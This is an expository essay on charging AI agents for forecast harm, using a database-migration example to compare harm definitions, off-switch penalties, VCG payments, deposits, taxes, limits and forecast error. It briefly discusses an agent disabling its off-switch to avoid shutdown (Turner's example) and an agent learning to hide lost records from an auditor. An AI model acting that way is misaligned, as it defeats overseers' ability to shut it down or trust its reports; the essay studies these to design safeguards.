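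In one calculation for the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, a dose lower than the one that works best on average cuts harm by 90 per cent and reduces the average benefit by only 2 per cent. For most jobs, it is more practical to price an action by the change in expected loss, with added weight on harm where causing a loss seems worse than failing to prevent one.

### When the damage would have happened anyway

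Measuring harm against doing nothing gives a counterintuitive result when something else was about to cause the same damage. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) gives the example of a military drone that bombs a camp of refugees whom rebels were about to kill. The refugees are no worse off than if the drone had done nothing, but most people would say the drone harmed them.

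Their definition departs from the counterfactual one in two ways. To test whether an action caused an outcome, they ask what would have happened under a different action while allowing some other facts to stay as they actually were, such as the fact that the rebels killed nobody. They also compare the outcome with a default level of utility, *d*, as well as with the alternative. In *Quantifying Harm*, the amount of harm is

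max(0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o))

where u(o) is the utility of the actual outcome and u(o′) that of the outcome under an alternative action. If several alternatives qualify, the one that gives the largest figure counts.

Beckers and colleagues find that Treatment 1 harms 16 per cent of patients and Treatment 2 harms 20 per cent, whereas Richens and colleagues find 0 and 10 per cent. Treatment 2 would have cured four-fifths of the 20 per cent of patients who die after Treatment 1, which gives the 16 per cent. The 20 per cent for Treatment 2 includes everyone it kills, even those whom the disease would have killed. Beckers and colleagues object that Richens and colleagues use too simple a test of causation, compare each treatment only with no treatment, and take the result of no treatment as the default.

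Richens and colleagues reply that harmless actions sometimes count as harmful under the rival definition, and that it is too hard to compute except in simple models. For example, they could not apply it to their drug doses because doses vary continuously.

People can also dispute the default utility. Beckers and colleagues imagine a hospital whose AI system overlooks an operable tumour. The family compares the patient's death with what a human doctor would probably have achieved. The hospital says that because the system is more accurate overall, the only fair comparison is with other outcomes of using the system. Beckers and colleagues regard this as a merit of their definition, because it shows exactly where the two sides disagree. But to set a charge, the designer has to choose one default before the agent acts.

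The designer cannot leave this choice to the agent and rely on its behaviour to check it. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* that an observer cannot work out from behaviour alone how much harm an AI system believes its decisions cause. Even when a system predicts the effects of its decisions perfectly in training, different internal models can fit everything the observer has seen and still lead to different decisions in a new environment.

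### Delayed effects

A baseline must also specify a length of time. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, studies agents that are penalized for changing their ability to pursue a set of other goals. The penalty is meant to discourage side effects that nobody thought to list. The simplest version compares each action with doing nothing for one step.

In one of his examples, an agent will be switched off after two steps unless it disables the off-switch. The only other goal is to stay on, which earns 1 point per step, and each step of delay multiplies the value of a point by γ, a number slightly below 1. Disabling the switch now is worth

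1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ)

Being switched off has a value of 0, so the penalty for disabling the switch should be 1/(1 − γ). But the one-step comparison gives a penalty of only 1, because an agent that does nothing for one step can still disable the switch at the next, which is worth γ/(1 − γ). In Turner's experiments γ was 0.996, so the penalty was 1 instead of 250.

His remedy is to simulate both branches for several steps, with the agent doing nothing further in either, and to compare where they end up. He tested several versions in five small grid worlds:

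| Baseline | What the agent's action is compared with | Tests failed |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The situation at the outset | Disabled the off-switch; stopped a pallet that it should have left alone |
| Inaction | A world where the agent never acted | Rescued a vase for a reward, then put it back to be destroyed |
| One-step inaction | Doing nothing for the current step | Disabled the off-switch |
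| Simulated inaction | Doing nothing for the current step and several more | None |

The versions that simulated ahead had perfect models of very simple worlds, but a real forecaster will sometimes mispredict the later steps.

A staged migration could avoid a one-step charge in the same way. Suppose the agent copies the records without a backup, and the old server erases itself a week later. A one-step comparison shows almost no harm from the copying, because the agent could still make a backup the next day. When the server erases itself, the agent is not acting, so there is no action to charge for. The forecast for the copying step has to cover the full three months and be based on what the agent will probably do next, which may be far from the best it could do.

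### Harm caused by several agents

When several agents act, comparing each agent's action separately with what would have happened without it can make the total charge too high or zero. Suppose two servers each hold a copy of the records and two agents each wipe one. The records would have survived if either agent had held back, so each is charged for the full loss, and the charges total 400,000, twice the loss. If both agents instead wipe the only copy, both charges are zero, because the other agent would have wiped it anyway.

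The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, a method from economics for making joint decisions, compares whole combinations of actions instead. Each agent *i* reports a value vᵢ(a) for every joint action *a*, and the mechanism chooses a*, the joint action with the highest total. Agent *i* then makes the pivot payment:

pᵢ = max_b Σ_{j≠i} vⱼ(b) − Σ_{j≠i} vⱼ(a*)

This is the charge that Ng and colleagues use: the most the other agents could have had, minus what they actually get. After the payment, agent *i* is left with

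vᵢ(a*) + Σ_{j≠i} vⱼ(a*) − max_b Σ_{j≠i} vⱼ(b)

The first two terms add up to everyone's total value, and the last does not depend on agent *i*'s report. Agent *i* therefore does best when the mechanism picks the joint action with the highest total, and a truthful report leads the mechanism to pick that action.

In the original migration example, where the old system was safe, a second agent could represent the customers. It would value migrating without a backup at −200, migrating with one at −2 and doing nothing at 0. Adding the migrating agent's values gives totals of −100, 68 and 0, so the mechanism selects migrating with a backup. The migrating agent pays 0 − (−2) = 2, which equals the forecast charge.

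But the customers' agent also has to pay. Without it, the migrating agent would have had 100 instead of 70, so the customers' agent pays 30 for insisting on a backup. Ng and colleagues describe a similar oddity in a sale, where the rule makes an owner pay to keep its own property. They can remove that payment by changing the first term of the formula, but the mechanism then has to subsidise trades. Simply exempting the customers' agent would be a mistake, because it could then stop the job without paying by claiming that even a migration with a backup would cost 80.

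### Agents that learn and plan different distances ahead

Ng and colleagues' agents report the value of a joint action as the reward they expect within their own horizons minus the payments they expect to make later. If every agent knows the environment, each does best by reporting truthfully when the others do.

In one of their examples, a factory makes one perishable product at each of two steps, and three agents value it at 100, 80 and 60. The third agent is absent at the first step. If each agent reports what it could earn by choosing every action itself, without subtracting future payments, the mechanism may reserve the first product for the absent agent, which lowers total value from 180 to 100.

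Real agents must learn both how the environment works and what they will be charged. Ng and colleagues survey algorithms for this, and note earlier findings that truthfulness is harder to ensure while agents are still learning their own values.

They apply the idea to the paperclip maximizer, a thought experiment about an AI system that turns all available resources into paperclips. As production grows, each additional paperclip is worth less to the system, and stopping production is worth more to everyone else. The mechanism stops production once stopping is worth more to the others combined than continuing is worth to the system. They concede that this fails if one agent's interests outweigh everyone else's, and that nobody can force powerful agents to use the mechanism outside a platform built for it.

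In their pollution example, two oil refineries can each make 100 million litres of fuel a day at a profit of $0.20 a litre, and the second emits twice as much greenhouse gas per litre as the first. With no price on pollution, they emit 302,664 tons a day. A fixed price of $190 a ton brings that below 29,000. A regulator could instead cap emissions at 15,000 tons and auction the permits in five lots, with the winner of each lot paying the other refinery's bid. If each refinery bids what a lot is worth to it at the time, the permits bring in $11.2 million, or about $750 a ton.

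Ng and colleagues then replaced the bidders with agents that learned by trial and error. When each agent was rewarded for its own profit, the average price settled at $100. When both were rewarded for their joint profit, it fell to zero, although they never communicated and saw only how many permits each held. Agents rewarded for beating each other kept it around $550. The cap limited emissions in every case, but the price reflected how the agents were rewarded more than the damage from emissions.

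The people who breathe the air do not bid in this auction, so the pivot payment covers only the loss one refinery imposes on the other. Only the cap, which the regulator sets, protects them.

The mechanism also misses losses that occur further ahead than its participants look. If the customers' agent looks only one month ahead, it values all three options at 0, and the mechanism chooses to migrate without a backup. The paperclip argument has the same weakness, because agents that look only a few steps ahead will not value stopping production until the damage is close, which may be too late. A designer can fix this by entering the harm forecast as if it were another participant's valuation. If the forecast supplies the original values of −200, −2 and 0, the mechanism again chooses the backup and charges 2.

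### A question for the migration

The forecast question should settle each of these choices in advance. The loss takes three months to surface, so the question covers four. It asks for the number of customers affected, which the company can convert into money at 20 per customer. A 1 in 1,000 chance of affecting 10,000 customers then gives the charge of 200. The company should ask the same question about migrating with a backup and about leaving the database alone, then subtract the expected loss from leaving it alone from that of each migration option. Forecasters should estimate what would happen if the company ordered the action, which can differ from what usually happens when agents choose it themselves.

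> The company orders the agent to move the customer database on 1 March without first making a backup. What is the probability that an independent auditor will find, on 1 July, at least one customer with records that existed on 1 March and that the company cannot restore from any copy? If there are any such customers, how many do you expect?

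## Setting the charge and settling it later

Once forecasters have estimated the probability and size of a loss, the company can build a charge based on that estimate into its agent's reward, or a regulator can bill the company. The simplest charge equals the expected harm and is not corrected later. The charge could also include an extra amount for uncertainty or extreme losses, take the form of a refundable deposit, or be adjusted once the outcome is clear. These rules differ in who pays for a mistaken forecast and in how much of the payment affects a short-horizon agent's decisions.

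### Four rules for one forecast

In the database migration, final charges based on expected harm alone are 200 without a backup and 2 with one. Suppose the charges go into a fund for people who lose records, and some jobs are so urgent that the agent pays the 200 and skips the backup. If the true chance of a loss is 1 in 500, a thousand such jobs add 200,000 to the fund but cause about 400,000 in losses, leaving customers to bear the remaining 200,000 or so. If the forecast is too high, the company overpays or gives up work worth doing.

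Uncertainty about the probability is not by itself a reason to charge more. If the chance of a loss is equally likely to be 1 in 2,000 or 3 in 2,000, it averages 1 in 1,000, so with an average loss of 200,000 the expected harm is still 200. A higher charge needs another justification, such as a judgment that very large losses should count for more than their amount. Suppose 99 per cent of losses cost 100,000 and the rest cost 10.1 million, which keeps the average at 200,000. Counting the very large losses double raises the charge of 200 to 301 and the charge of 2 to about 3.

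Additions to the charge can also discourage the safer action. Suppose the backup software is new, so the highest plausible chance of a loss with a backup is 1 in 2,000. Charging for that worst case subtracts 100, which leaves the agent with −30, so it does nothing. It gives up a job worth 68 because forecasters know little about the safer method. Doubling both charges would avoid this, since the agent would still have 66 after making the backup. With either kind of addition, the company pays more than the average harm and so bears more of the cost of caution.

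Environmental economists call a returnable deposit an assurance bond. Costanza and Perrings proposed one in *A flexible assurance bonding system for improved environmental management* because they thought existing regulation provoked legal fights and suppressed innovation. Costanza and Cornwell (1992) argue in *The 4P Approach to Dealing with Scientific Uncertainty* that bonds could shift the burden of proof and build uncertainty into what polluters pay and when. Kysar recommends them in *Ecologic* for fields such as nanotechnology, where both the risks and benefits are very uncertain.

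A deposit requires an estimate of the largest loss but not of its probability. If the company deposits 200,000 for three months, it expects to lose 200 of it by skipping the backup and 2 by making one. These figures depend on the true probabilities, so a mistaken forecast does not change what the company owes. But at an interest rate of 4 per cent a year, tying up the money for three months costs 2,000, which is 20 times the gain from the job, so the deposit would have to earn interest.

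A short-horizon agent treats a deposit only as a cost. If both ways of migrating require the same deposit, the agent still prefers to skip the backup, and if the deposit is above 100, it refuses the job. A deposit of 200 for migrating without a backup and 2 for migrating with one would lead it to make the backup, but only because the deposits affect it in the same way as a forecast charge.

The remaining rule collects a forecast charge, *c*, at once and later replaces it with the actual loss. If y is 1 when a loss L occurs and 0 when it does not, the total payment is

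c + (yL − c) = yL

Settlement cancels the forecast out of the total, so the company ends up paying for the harm that actually occurred. Of 1,000 migrations without a backup, typically 999 end in a refund of 200 and one in a further bill of 199,800. A company that looks ahead and can pay the bill therefore has the same incentive as under full liability. A short-horizon agent responds only to the initial charge, *c*, so a bad forecast can still lead it to the wrong action.

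| Rule | Payment at the time of action, without and with a backup | Later payment | Who bears an error in the probability | What a short-horizon agent counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | 200 and 2 | None | Customers if it is too low, the company if it is too high | The whole charge |
| Double the expected harm | 400 and 4 | None | The company, unless the true risk is more than double the forecast | The whole charge |
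| Deposit | 200,000 for either | Refund if no loss appears | The company | The deposit, as if it were lost for good |
| Corrected charge | 200 and 2 | Actual loss minus the charge | The company, and customers if it cannot pay | The first payment only |

Shavell analyzes a similar combination of early and late payments. In his model, injurers sometimes escape suit, and the best policy is to make those who are sued pay for the full harm and use a tax to cover the expected harm that liability doesn't cover. If customers trace 60 per cent of losses to the company, skipping the backup raises its expected liability by about 119, far more than the 30 it saves, so the company makes the backup. The remaining expected harm is 2, so the tax need only be 0.8.

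Shavell relies on liability as much as possible because it reflects precautions that the tax authority cannot see. But a short-horizon agent ignores the liability, so its own charge has to cover the full expected harm.

### Charging the agent or its owner

A corrected charge can be split between the agent and the company that owns it. The agent pays the forecast charge when it acts, and the company settles the difference three months later. But billing the company has no effect on the agent unless the company changes the agent's reward, budget or instructions.

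The owner can apply the charge to the agent during training by subtracting the forecast amount from the reward for each action. The agent then learns to make backups, and nobody has to charge it after training. But it may keep the same habits if the rates change later. Developers could train it to respond to new rates by showing it the charge before each action and varying the amount.

If the agent's score includes unspent money, a charge to its budget works like any other deduction from the score. Otherwise, the charge only determines which actions the agent can afford. The agent compares 100 with 70 and skips the backup whenever its budget covers the 200 charge. With a budget of 150, it cannot pay the charge, so it makes the backup.

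If the owner instead waited for the outcome and lowered the reward for any job that lost records, it would lose the benefits of a short horizon, and the agent might learn to hide missing records from the auditor. It is safer for the owner to use the outcome to correct the forecasts for later jobs.

Some owners may not pass a price on to their agents. Weitzman observed in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) that companies almost never allocate resources internally by setting prices and letting their divisions maximize profit. Ford and General Motors ran limited trials of such schemes and dropped them. He allowed that companies might have good reasons to avoid internal prices, such as side effects between divisions. An owner facing a bill for lost records may likewise order its agents to make backups.

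### When the owner thinks the risk is smaller

An owner that pays for actual harm will base the agent's charge on its own beliefs. If the owner thinks skipping the backup carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a loss, it expects skipping to cost 20 and save 30. It will let the agent skip the backup, even if a regulator correctly puts the chance at 1 in 1,000.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, study this disagreement. In their model, a developer can release an AI system to all N households or test it on some of them first. Let v be the system's value to a user, after subtracting any harm to that user. Each user also imposes some harm on every household. The regulator expects this harm to be h_s and the developer expects it to be h_d, which is lower. The developer suffers a share χ of one household's harm, where χ is 0 or 1. By the regulator's estimate,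 which Guerreiro and colleagues use to measure welfare, release is worthwhile if

v ≥ (N + χ)h_s

The developer's own condition for release depends on the tax:

| Tax | The developer releases the system if |
|---|---|
| None | v ≥ χh_d |
| Actual harm | v ≥ (N + χ)h_d |
| Harm that the regulator expects | v ≥ Nh_s + χh_d |

A tax on actual harm works perfectly if the developer and the regulator agree on how much harm to expect. If the developer is more optimistic, it expects too small a bill, and a developer who expects no harm will release anything. A tax on the harm that the regulator expects leaves a much smaller error, χ(h_s − h_d), which is at most the harm to a single household and is negligible when there are a million households.

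The larger problem comes before release, when the developer chooses how many people to test the system on. An optimistic developer expects good results, so it overestimates the value of testing and exposes too many people. The regulator could adjust the tax to offset this, but it would need to know the developer's beliefs, and the developer would have a reason to claim to be pessimistic if it knew that doing so would lower its tax.

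An earlier version of the paper, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), reaches the same broad conclusion that taxes on actual harm distort both testing and release, while taxes on expected harm can correct release but may lead to too much testing. The 2026 version also examines a developer who cannot pay more than its sales revenue. In that case, taxes on actual harm fail to correct either testing or release, even when everyone agrees about the risk, but taxes on expected harm still lead to the right release decision.

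Guerreiro and colleagues propose a two-stage remedy. If the regulator expects little harm, it allows full release at once. Otherwise, it first allows a test on a limited number of people, setting a higher limit when the information is more valuable relative to the harm that testing may cause. It then uses the results to approve full release or order withdrawal. The regulator needs only its own estimates, because a developer who is more optimistic will always test on as many people as the limit allows.

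They prove that this gives the best outcome in their model and that a tax at a constant rate per user generally does not. A more complicated tax, which confiscated the revenue of any developer that chose the wrong test size, would work equally well.

The remedy depends on tests that reveal the harm. A short trial of migrations without a backup would probably produce no loss, so the regulator would learn very little from it. The remedy also depends on being able to withdraw the system. If release is irreversible, the regulator can only approve or forbid it at the start.

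### Prices that depend on the outcome

A regulator may not know enough to set a tax in advance. Andrei and Garlappi (2025), in *The Quiet Hand of Regulation*, propose letting the price depend on what happens. Suppose company *i* does an amount aᵢ of something useful, such as making backups, and the average company does A. After everyone sees the overall outcome Ω, the company receives

Tᵢ = (aᵢ − A) × p(Ω)

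or pays if the result is negative. The regulator announces in advance how the price p will depend on the outcome. The best choice is

p(Ω) = κS′(Ω)

where κ is the improvement in the outcome from one more unit of the action, and S′(Ω) is the value to society of one more unit of improvement.

In a version of the migration example with many companies, the outcome could be the number of databases lost in a year. Each additional backup prevents 0.00099 losses on average. If each loss costs society 200,000, the price is 198 per backup. In a bad year, when data-recovery firms can't keep up, each loss might cost 300,000, which would raise the price to 297. A company that made 20 more backups than average would then receive 5,940, and one that made 20 fewer would pay 5,940. The payments across all companies always add up to zero.

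Each company forecasts the price from what it knows and uses that forecast to choose how many backups to make. Andrei and Garlappi prove that this achieves the best result possible without pooling the companies' private information. The regulator does not need to know the companies' costs or the chance of a bad year.

The scheme also partly solves the problem of optimistic owners. Under liability, an owner who underestimates the risk expects a small bill. Under this scheme, the same owner earns at least 198 for each extra backup whether or not the year is bad, because the payment depends on the action as well as the outcome. Optimism matters only because it leads the owner to expect fewer bad years, and so a lower average price.

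But the regulator still has to know κ. In the example, κ is the difference between the chances of a loss with and without a backup, which is what a harm forecast has to estimate. Andrei and Garlappi assume that κ is known and is the same for everyone. Their scheme therefore still requires a forecast of what the action itself does, though not of general conditions.

Andrei and Garlappi also assume a very large number of small participants and an outcome that everyone can verify, and they make no claims about other cases. A market with a few large AI developers would not satisfy the first assumption. Because the payment comes after the outcome, it can influence a short-horizon agent only if the owner forecasts the price and charges the agent in advance.

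### When a limit works better than a price

Instead of charging for each skipped backup, the company could allow its agents to skip a fixed number. Weitzman's 1974 paper compares the two approaches when the regulator is uncertain about the cost of complying. For an agent, that cost is the gain it gives up by avoiding a risky action. Let G be the rate at which the gain from one more risky action falls as the number of such actions grows, and H the rate at which the harm from one more rises. If σ² is the variance of the regulator's error about the gain, Weitzman's formula becomes

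Average advantage of a price over a limit = σ²(G − H) / 2G²

A price is better if G is larger than H, and a limit is better if H is larger. *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions* (Weitzman, 2019) finds that the same comparison holds for each of several jurisdictions that pollute one another, if their uncertainties are independent.

Suppose that skipping a backup saves 247 on the most urgent job, 246 on the next and so on, so that G is 1. The company's estimates of these savings may all be too high or too low by 40. It can charge 198 for each skipped backup or allow 50 of them. If its estimates are right, both policies lead to about 50 skipped backups. If the savings are 40 higher than it thought, the charge leads to 90 skipped backups, and if they are 40 lower, it leads to 10.

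| Harm from one more skipped backup | Best number if savings are higher or lower | Average loss with the charge | Average loss with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 198 | 90 or 10 | 0 | 800 |
| Rises by 3 each time, reaching 198 at the 50th | 60 or 40 | 1,800 | 200 |

Harm might rise this way if one small team had to recover all the lost records. One of Weitzman's examples is the point at which pollution makes a river unfit for swimming. In such cases and in emergencies, he writes, it is not worthwhile to "fool around" with prices.

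Prices are also hard to use when many jobs are alike. If skipping the backup saves exactly 30 on every job, the agents will skip every backup at an extra charge of 29 and none at 31. No single charge will produce 50 skipped backups out of 1,000.

Uncertainty about the level of harm does not favour a limit over a charge. The company would set either one using the same mistaken forecast, and in Weitzman's model the error causes the same loss under either policy. A limit becomes more attractive if the gain from an action and the harm it does rise together. During a system outage, for example, skipping a backup may save more time and also be more dangerous. Under a fixed charge, the agent then skips the most backups when skipping them does the most damage.

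The case for a price is stronger when many units have independent costs, because each unit responds to its own circumstances. Weitzman gives the example of three sulphur dioxide emitters with different technologies, as opposed to one large source. A company that runs a thousand copies of the same agent on similar jobs benefits less, because if it misjudges the savings on one job, it probably misjudges them on the others too.

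## How much bias and noise a charge can bear

An agent uses charges only to rank its actions, so a forecast error changes the agent's choice only if it changes which action ranks first. In the database migration, a forecaster could overstate every risk thirtyfold and the agent would still make the backup. In other jobs, an error of 10 per cent in one forecast is enough to make the agent choose wrongly.

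### The deterrence condition

Suppose an agent can take a risky action R or a safer action S, with gains g_R and g_S and charges c_R and c_S. It chooses S if g_S − c_S is larger than g_R − c_R, which is the same as

c_R − c_S > g_R − g_S

The right-hand side is the deterrence margin, and the difference between the charges must exceed it. Raising both charges by the same amount doesn't change this comparison, but it may make the agent drop the job. If doing nothing earns 0 and carries no charge, g_S must also exceed c_S.

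In the migration, the margin is 30 and the exact charges are 200 and 2. If every forecast is wrong by the same factor *k*, the agent makes the backup as long as

198k > 30 and 2k < 70

so *k* can be anywhere between about 0.15 and 35. Below that range the agent skips the backup, and above it the agent does nothing.

Few jobs leave this much room for error. The range is wide here because a backup removes 99 per cent of the risk and lowers the gain only slightly. The choice is closer when the agent has to remove duplicate entries from the database. It can run a script over everything at once, for a gain of 200 and a 7.5 in 10,000 chance of losing 200,000. Or it can work in stages and check each one, for a gain of 160 and a 5 in 10,000 chance of the same loss. The exact charges are 150 and 100, which leave 50 for the script and 60 for the stages. The agent should therefore work in stages, but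 the script's charge is only 50 higher and its gain is 40 higher.

| Which charges are wrong | Factors that leave the migration choice correct | Factors that leave the clean-up choice correct |
|---|---|---|
| All, by the same factor | 0.15 to 35 | 0.8 to 1.6 |
| Only the riskier action's | Above 0.16 | Above 0.93 |
| Only the safer action's | Below 35 | Below 1.1 |

In the clean-up, a forecaster who understates both risks by 15 per cent does not change the agent's choice. One who understates only the script's risk by 10 per cent lowers its charge to 135, and the agent runs the script. Having the same forecaster assess all the actions in a job by the same method is therefore safer. If the script's vendor assesses the script and a cautious engineer assesses the stages, the difference in their habits could easily outweigh the real difference in risk.

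A narrow range is less alarming than it looks, because the choices that a small error can reverse are often ones where the mistake costs little. Let M be the margin and k_L the lowest shared factor that still gives the right choice. The exact charges then differ by M/k_L, so wrongly taking the risky action loses

M/k_L − M = M(1/k_L − 1)

The loss is 168 for the migration and only 10 for the clean-up. But the loss is small only relative to the margin. If the margin were 4 million instead of 40, the same range would mean a loss of 1 million. Overcharging also loses more in the clean-up, because an agent that does nothing gives up 60.

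When an agent can vary its care in small steps, any bias in the charges does some harm, though a small bias does very little. Suppose that spending *s* on checks leaves an expected harm of 400/*s*. The total cost, *s* + 400/*s*, is lowest at *s* = 20, where it is 40. If the charges are *k* times the right level, the agent spends 20√*k*. With charges at half the right level, it spends about 14 and the total cost rises by 6 per cent. At a tenth of the right level, the total cost rises by 74 per cent.

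### Noise before and after the action

Unlike bias, which pushes every forecast in the same direction, noise varies from one forecast to the next. Suppose the forecast charge for skipping the backup is the true charge times a random factor with a median of 1, so it is too high half the time and too low half the time. Let the factor be lognormal, meaning its logarithm follows a bell curve, and let σ be the standard deviation of that logarithm. About two-thirds of forecasts are within a factor of 2.7 of the truth at σ = 1, and within a factor of 7.4 at σ = 2. The charge for making the backup stays at 2.

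An agent that sees the charge before acting skips the backup whenever the charge is below 32, which happens when the random factor is below 0.16. The probability of this is

Φ(ln 0.16 / σ)

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a point. It is about 3 per cent at σ = 1 and 18 per cent at σ = 2. Each mistake loses 168 on average, so the noise costs about 6 or 30 per job.

A high average charge does not prevent these mistakes. A lognormal factor with a median of 1 has a mean above 1, and at σ = 2 the mean is 7.4. The average charge is then almost 1,500, yet the agent still skips the backup in 18 per cent of jobs. If the company noticed the high average and divided every charge by 7.4, the average would be exactly right and the agent would skip the backup in 53 per cent of jobs. (At σ = 1, the same correction raises the figure from 3 to 9 per cent.)

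Noise does less damage when it affects both actions' charges alike. In the clean-up, the agent runs the script about 25 per cent of the time when noise of σ = 0.1 affects only the script's charge, but about 1 per cent of the time when the same random factor multiplies both charges.

If the agent learns the charge only after acting, it cannot exploit a forecast that happens to be low, and its choice depends on the average charge. If charges average 200, it makes the backup every time, however noisy they are. An agent in training still has to learn that average from experience, which takes about 10 migrations without a backup at σ = 1 and about 300 at σ = 2. It would need 5,700 to learn equally well from actual losses.

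Economists drew the same distinction in the law of damages. Kaplow and Shavell (1996), in *Accuracy in the Assessment of Damages*, argue that measuring harm more accurately leads people to match their care to the harm they might cause, but only to the extent that they know how much harm that is when they choose their precautions.

The legal scholar Louis Kaplow works through three cases in *Information and the Aim of Adjudication*. A careless driver cannot know who will be hurt or how badly, so a court that always awards the average harm deters him exactly as much as a court that measures each injury. Someone about to break a contract may know quite well how much the other side will lose, so accurate damages improve the decision. In the third case, people can find out the harm in advance, but doing so takes money or effort. Those whose gain is far above or below the average harm don't bother,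 because the answer would probably not change what they do.

Kaplow assumes strict liability, a court that hears every case, and awards that are right at least on average. Under those assumptions, his result for the careless driver also applies to an agent that learns its charge only after acting. His result for foreseeable harm should be applied more carefully, because it concerns people who know the true harm. An agent that sees a forecast charge in advance will respond to the forecast's errors as much as to the true harm. Rasmusen makes a similar distinction for people deciding whether to sue, who take account of a court's errors only if they can predict them.

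A company with very noisy forecasts may therefore do better to charge the average for each type of action. The agent could then no longer be allowed to skip a backup when little is at risk, so an average charge makes sense only if the noise does more damage than ignoring the differences between jobs. If forecasts are expensive, the company can also start with a rough one and buy a better one only when the rough charge is close to the point where the agent would choose differently.

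### Mistakes about what the agent did

A charging system can misjudge both the size of the risk and which action the agent took. Suppose the company charges 200 if a monitor finds no backup and 2 if it finds one. Let ε₁ be the chance that the monitor misses a real backup, and ε₂ the chance that it reports a backup that does not exist.

Research on mistaken liability, which includes Polinsky and Shavell (1989), in *Legal Error, Litigation, and the Incentive to Obey the Law*, covers the same two mistakes. Rizzolli and Stanca (2012), in *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence*, set out the standard model, in which a court may punish an innocent person with probability ε₁ or acquit a guilty one with probability ε₂. Someone who could gain *g* from a crime and faces a fine *f* compares an expected fine of (1 − ε₂)f for committing it with ε₁f for staying honest. The law deters him if

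(1 − ε₁ − ε₂) × f > g

Both kinds of mistake weaken deterrence equally, because a wrongful acquittal lowers the expected penalty for committing a crime and a wrongful conviction raises the expected penalty for obeying the law. The deterrence condition is the same as before, with average charges in place of exact ones. For the migration, it becomes 198 × (1 − ε₁ − ε₂) > 30, so the two error rates can add up to almost 85 per cent before an agent that cannot foresee the mistakes starts skipping backups.

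But the two mistakes differ in how they affect whether the agent does the job at all. With wrongful charges, the average charge for making a backup is 2 + 198ε₁. Once ε₁ is above about 34 per cent, this exceeds the gain of 70 and the agent does nothing. Kaplow calls this effect chilling, and argues that a court deciding how much evidence to require should weigh it against the harm that stricter enforcement deters.

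Wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals weaken deterrence equally only if people are risk neutral, meaning they care only about average outcomes. A thief who pays a fine still has what he stole, while an innocent person who pays the same fine ends up poorer than he started. People who dislike risk mind the innocent person's loss more, so Rizzolli and Stanca predict that wrongful convictions will weaken deterrence more than wrongful acquittals.

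An experiment tested this with students in Milan, who could take €10 from another participant and might have to pay a €10 fine. With no mistakes in who was fined, 29 per cent stole. With various combinations of mistakes, 77 to 87 per cent did. In a second study of 144 students who each made one decision, 92 per cent stole when honest people had a 50 per cent chance of a fine, compared with 75 per cent when thieves had a 50 per cent chance of escaping one. The gap disappeared when the experimenters adjusted the students' starting money so that the stakes were equal, which suggests that risk aversion explains the gap.

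The jump from 29 per cent is a poor guide to how much error a charge can bear in general, because the experiment left no room for error. The fine equalled the gain, so even without mistakes a thief did as well on average as an honest participant, and any mistake made theft profitable. The asymmetry also should not carry over to an agent trained to maximize its average score, unless the designer deliberately makes the agent risk-averse.

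### Uncertain cut-offs

Some systems charge only for conduct that falls short of a standard. *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell, 1985) studies people who must act before they know exactly where a court will set the standard. Anyone who fails to meet it pays for the full harm, and everyone else pays nothing.

Let x be the amount of risk a person takes, x* the best amount for society, L(x) the expected harm, and F(x) the probability that the court sets the permitted level below x. At x*, the person's gain from taking slightly more risk is

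[1 − F(x*)] × L′(x*) − F′(x*) × L(x*)

where the prime marks a rate of change. The first term reflects the chance of paying nothing, which encourages too much risk. The second reflects the greater chance of having to pay for the whole harm, which encourages too much caution. Either can be larger, even if the court's errors are equally likely in both directions.

For example, suppose the optimal risk of losing 200,000 is 1 in 1,000, and the company charges an agent the full expected harm if a reviewer decides that the risk was too high. The reviewer's limit is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5 in 1,000. If the agent reduces the risk from 1 to 0.9 in 1,000, the expected harm falls by 20. But the agent's chance of paying also falls, from 50 to 40 per cent, so its average payment drops by 28, from 100 to 72. Because the agent saves more than the harm it prevents, it will spend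 too much on care. If the company instead skipped the review, exempted a random half of all jobs and charged the full expected harm for the rest, the same reduction would save the agent only 10, and it would spend too little.

A plain forecast charge avoids both distortions because the agent pays for every unit of risk and there is no cut-off. Calfee and Craswell reach the same conclusion about rules that always make people pay for the harm they cause, regardless of the standard. The problem returns if the company waives small charges or lets reviewers decide case by case whether to charge.

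They also find that if violators pay only for the harm above what the standard permits, uncertainty can still make people too careless but no longer too cautious. Dividing that payment by the probability of liability then corrects the incentive. The same adjustment is too large when violators pay for the full harm. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* (2017) summarizes later work on risk-neutral firms, in which the effect of uncertainty also depends on its source and on how authorities choose whom to pursue.

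### Why good average calibration is not enough

A company that wants to know whether its forecasts are good enough will probably look at a calibration score. The most widely studied is expected calibration error, which Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, write as

(1/T) × Σ nᵢ |qᵢ − mᵢ/nᵢ|

The forecaster makes T forecasts. It states the probability qᵢ on nᵢ occasions, and the event happens on mᵢ of them. The score is the average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies.

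Suppose half of the forecasts are for migrations with a backup and are exactly right. For the other half, where the true risk is 1 in 1,000, one forecaster predicts 0.1 in 1,000 and another predicts 1.9 in 1,000. Both have an expected calibration error of 0.045 percentage points. The low forecast gives a charge of 20, so the agent skips the backup, causing a loss of 168. The high forecast gives a charge of 380, which causes no loss.

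Hu and Wu propose scoring forecasts by their effect on decisions instead. A company could use a forecaster's records to check how often events happen at each stated probability. If events happen 20 per cent of the time when the forecaster says 40 per cent, the company can treat every 40 per cent forecast as 20 per cent. Hu and Wu's Calibration Decision Loss is the most that such a correction could improve anyone's payoff, over all possible decisions. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) separates this worst case from the loss on one fixed decision, which is 168 and 0 for the two forecasters above.

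The worst-case measure assumes that payoffs lie between 0 and 1. The migration could lose 200,000, so scaling its payoffs to fit that range turns 168 into about 0.0008. A score that would look excellent for most purposes can therefore hide a serious error about a rare, large loss.

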